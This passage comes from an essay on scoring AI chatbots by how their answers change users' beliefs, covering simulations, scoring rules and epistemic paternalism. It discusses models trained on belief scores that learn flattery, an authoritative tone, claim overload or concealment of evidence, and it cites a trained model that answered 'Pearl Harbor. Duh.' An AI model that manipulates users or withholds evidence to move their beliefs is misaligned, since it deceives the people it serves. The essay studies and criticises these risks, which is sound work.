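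Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Their ratings correlated 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.61 with the share of the speaker's messages that contained a falsehood. In this small sample, the effect on the listener's beliefs matched people's idea of deception better than the frequency of falsehoods did.

Like V-value, this measure would reward exaggeration by a speaker who was unsure of the facts, but in these conversations the speaker knows them.

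All three teams used simulated readers or listeners for training. Band and colleagues found that their simulated readers agreed closely with human ones, but in the medical experiment simulated patients were a poor guide to real people. Extracting a stated probability from a paragraph is easier to simulate than deciding which symptoms to mention.

### Simulating a community

Olsson tried to calculate V-value without human participants. He and Staffan Angere built Laputa, a program that simulates people who investigate a question and talk to one another. Each simulated person has a starting degree of belief, a chance of investigating, and a level of accuracy when they do. Links between them determine who can hear whom and how much each hearer trusts each speaker. At every step, the program updates their beliefs and trust by Bayes' rule. It generates many such networks at random and averages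 the change in belief across them.

Olsson used Laputa to compare truth telling with lying. Truth tellers assert a proposition when their degree of belief in it is above 0.9, and liars assert it when their degree of belief is below 0.1. After 100 steps, truth telling had a V-value of 0.292 and lying had a V-value of 0.098, out of a possible 0.5.

Surprisingly, lying has a positive value. Olsson explains that hearers gradually learn to distrust liars and to treat what they say as evidence for the opposite. Some of the gain presumably also comes from people's own investigations, which continue regardless of who is lying.

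These figures depend on strong assumptions. The simulated people are all interested in the same yes-or-no question, and the correct answer is always set to yes. They reason by Bayes' rule, and Olsson set their typical accuracy and their initial trust in themselves and others at around 0.75. Olsson notes that a lie is less informative when a question has more than two possible answers, because there are many ways to lie. For example, learning that a birthday is not 3 July barely helps anyone find the right date.

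The assumption about trust is also doubtful for chatbots. When Jones and colleagues withheld feedback, people found an assistant that was always wrong as persuasive as one that was always right. A simulation in which users soon detect a bad source would therefore understate the harm that source does. Laputa is more useful for working out the consequences of assumptions about trust than for predicting how a particular model will affect its users.

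### What an average leaves out

Goldman's four-person example becomes even more favourable under a proper scoring rule. The group's mean Brier penalty falls from 0.275 to 0.075. But one person's penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.16, because their belief in the truth fell from 0.90 to 0.60.

Giving priority to the worst informed would not help this person, who started out the best informed. Their loss would count only under a rule that limits how much worse anyone's beliefs may get or gives extra weight to certain people, as in Goldman's exception for a ship's crew. An evaluator should therefore publish the share of users whose beliefs got worse, and by how much, alongside the average.

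Differences between users can also be hard to establish. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment with 903 people in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The estimated reduction was 8.3 points for people who scored low on a measure of how seriously they had considered that they might be wrong, and 12.3 points for people who scored high. Even with a sample this large, the difference could easily be due to chance.

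Averages also don't show whether users make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time. Model A gives every user the same answer to a question, so all its users are right or all are wrong. Model B's errors are independent across users, so about one user in five is wrong on any question. Users who believe the answers have the same average V-value with either model.

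If five users discuss each question and adopt the majority's answer, they are still right 80 per cent of the time with model A, but 94 per cent of the time with model B. Olsson (2015) points out in *Answers to 5 Questions in Social Epistemology* that agreement counts as evidence only if the sources are to some degree independent. Five people who got the same answer from the same chatbot may take their agreement as confirmation even though it adds no evidence.

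Shared errors are more serious when millions of people use the same few models, because fewer people are left who would notice them. However, a developer who finds one can correct it for everybody. To detect shared errors, an evaluator has to put the same question to many users and report how often they are all wrong.

The timing of the measurement matters too. A model that raises V-value by 0.20 today and 0.05 after a month may do less good than one that raises it by 0.12 at both times. Beliefs can also spread to people who never used the model. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment in social networks in which participants with a personalised model moved further towards the truth than the control group. An experiment on isolated users would miss any beliefs, true or false, that they later passed on to friends.

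Cost is probably the main reason that benchmarks score answers instead. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which asked people for a probability before they talked to a model, planned for an 85 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. By the usual formula, having the same chance of detecting that effect between two separate groups takes about 450 people per group. Jackson and colleagues ranked 36 models. Testing that many on users, with one comparison group, would take more than 16,000 people, and detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many. Asking each person several questions would reduce these numbers somewhat. Developers would probably replace many of the models before the experiment ended.

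### The manipulation objection

The most important objection to scoring beliefs would remain even if measuring them were free:

1. A score for users' beliefs depends only on how close those beliefs are to the truth.
2. So it gives the same credit to an honest explanation and to flattery, pressure or withheld evidence, if they produce the same beliefs.
3. Where one of these other methods moves people further towards the truth, the score ranks it above the honest explanation, and a model trained on the score will learn to use it.
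4. It is wrong to influence people in these ways, even towards the truth.
5. A score for statements gives no reward for such methods.
6. So evaluators should score a model's statements and not its users' beliefs.

For example, suppose a parent asks whether the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism, which it doesn't. One answer mentions the retracted 1998 study that started the scare and explains what was wrong with it. Another describes the later research but leaves out the 1998 study. If the first answer leaves parents 90 per cent sure that the vaccine doesn't cause autism and the second leaves them 95 per cent sure, the second will get a higher belief score, although it omits something that many parents would want to know.

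Some evidence supports premise 3. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues removed the answer from each response before their simulated listener saw it, so the listener had to judge mainly by how the response sounded. The trained model learned to hedge when it was unsure, but also to adopt an authoritative tone when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it wrote "December", claimed 100 per cent confidence and gave as its reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The confidence was warranted, but the tone gave the listener no better reason to believe the answer.

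Simply making more claims may also persuade people, as it seemed to in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of claims also predicted how persuasive humans were, and that an AI that could write only a limited amount was no more persuasive than people. A model rewarded for changing beliefs might therefore learn to give users more facts than they can assess.

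Premise 5 is true but weaker than it looks, because a statement score neither rewards nor penalises flattery or selective evidence. Both answers about the vaccine would get full marks for factual precision. A model trained on both a statement score and users' ratings could still flatter users just as much, because the ratings would reward it.

### The veritist's replies

One reply is that manipulation scores badly once the evaluator counts all its effects. Goldman judged a practice over a wide range of applications, and pressure that makes people believe a model when it is right will also make them believe it when it is wrong. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and pushes its users to certainty, their mean Brier penalty is 0.20, compared with 0.16 if it leaves them 80 per cent sure. So a proper score already penalizes a model for making people more confident than its accuracy warrants.

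This reply gets weaker as models improve. For a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, the two penalties are 0.0100 and 0.0099. Such a model would lose almost nothing by pressuring users into certainty, and it might gain a lot if a gentler answer would have left many of them doubtful.

A veritist can also look for side effects on other beliefs. In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi (2025) argues that because pieces of evidence interact, interfering with what somebody knows about one question can distort their reasoning about others. A parent who later hears of the 1998 study from a friend might conclude that the chatbot hid it and stop believing what it says about other vaccines. An evaluator could include such related questions in the test. But Joshi concludes that the person interfering would need an exceptionally strong epistemic position, which people rarely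 have in practice. An evaluator trying to track every side effect would face a similar difficulty.

The boldest reply is to reject premise 4 in some cases. In a 1991 paper on what he called epistemic paternalism, Goldman considered the principle that anyone who controls evidence should share all the relevant evidence that is easy to provide. Judges break this principle when they keep hearsay, or a defendant's past crimes, from a jury. Goldman defended some such exclusions, because jurors who would misjudge the evidence may be more likely to reach the truth without it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot might be right to leave out a discredited study that most readers would take too seriously.

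Critics object that this takes away people's control over their own thinking. Croce notes in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* that philosophers commonly regard epistemic paternalism as a threat to freedom or to epistemic autonomy, which is roughly a person's ability to direct their own inquiries. According to *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, the problem is that the paternalist interferes without asking for people's approval, so their own agency plays no part.

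The jury is a special case because the rules of evidence are public, and lawyers for both sides can argue over what the judge should exclude. Jurors are also deciding somebody else's fate, so the defendant has a claim to be protected from their mistakes. A parent asking a model about a vaccine is forming their own belief, though also deciding for a child, and cannot see or challenge what the model has left out. The company that trained the model may also have commercial reasons for the omissions. Goldman's argument shows that withholding evidence can sometimes be justified, but it gives much less support to a company that does so secretly.

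In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks paternalists whether an epistemic improvement is valuable because it contributes to the person's wellbeing or because it has epistemic value. If it is valuable for wellbeing, nobody has a reason to interfere over a harmless mistake about a football score. If its value is purely epistemic, paternalists still have to explain why that value should override a person's wish to look at all the evidence and decide for themselves.

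Withholding cannot always be wrong, however, because every answer leaves something out. A user who asks for two sentences has agreed to miss most of the evidence. A more reasonable test is whether the answer would still help users who knew about the omission. The vaccine answer could include a note that it leaves out an early study the journal later retracted, and offer the details. If the answer would no longer help users who read that note, it depends on concealment, and the objection applies in full.

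### Understanding and good reasons

People often want more than a true belief. Suppose two people are each 95 per cent sure that antibiotics don't cure flu. One believes this only because a chatbot said so. The other also knows that antibiotics act on bacteria and that a virus causes flu. Their V-values on the question are the same, but most people would think the second is in a better position.

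A test with several follow-up questions could measure some of this advantage in veritistic terms, as additional true beliefs. Asked whether antibiotics cure colds, which are also viral, the second person can work out the answer and the first may not. Asking people how well they understand is a poor substitute, since they may feel well informed and be wrong. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) treats changes in political knowledge and changes in people's confidence in their understanding as separate outcomes.

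Follow-up questions do not measure everything that matters about users' beliefs. Goldman granted that justification and rationality are important topics. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* is broadly sympathetic to his position on paternalism but argues that veritism alone cannot assess it, because certain epistemic standings have a special value of their own.

A user who accepts everything a very accurate chatbot writes has many true beliefs but would have accepted the opposite just as readily. An evaluator could test for this by including some deliberately false answers, recording how many each user accepts, and correcting them afterwards. Two groups with equally accurate beliefs might get very different results on this test. A strict veritist would care about the difference only because it predicts future errors. Someone who values good reasons for their own sake would prefer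 the more discerning group even if the model never made another mistake.

### Using both kinds of score

The two kinds of score have different blind spots, so the cases where they disagree are informative:

| Statements | Users' beliefs | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | More accurate | The model informs people, though perhaps by questionable means |
| Accurate | Less accurate | Misleading omissions, unclear wording or agreement with users' mistakes |
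| Inaccurate | More accurate | Users ignore the errors, or useful lies |
| Inaccurate | Less accurate | Users believe the errors |

The third row would do well on a belief score alone, and the second would do well on a statement score alone. An evaluator could guard against both by setting a minimum standard for the accuracy of a model's statements, which rules out useful lies however well they work, and then ranking the models that meet it by what their users come to believe.

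It would also be affordable, because evaluators could run a statement benchmark on every new model and save experiments on users for a few widely used ones. The experiments would show how well the benchmark predicts changes in belief and where it needs correcting. For example, if users of one model keep doing worse than its benchmark score predicts, evaluators could look for missing caveats.

Adding the scores for statements and users' beliefs together would be a mistake, because a large enough improvement in users' beliefs could then offset some lies. But a minimum standard for statements may exclude a model that makes harmless errors and does people a lot of good.

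Even together, the scores would miss some of what the manipulation objection covers. The answer that leaves out the 1998 study contains no false statements and makes parents' beliefs more accurate, so it does well on both. An answer that flatters people into accepting a fact does well on both too. Evaluators who object to these methods have to look for them separately, for instance by listing the evidence that an answer must disclose, or by telling users how the model persuaded them and asking whether they mind.
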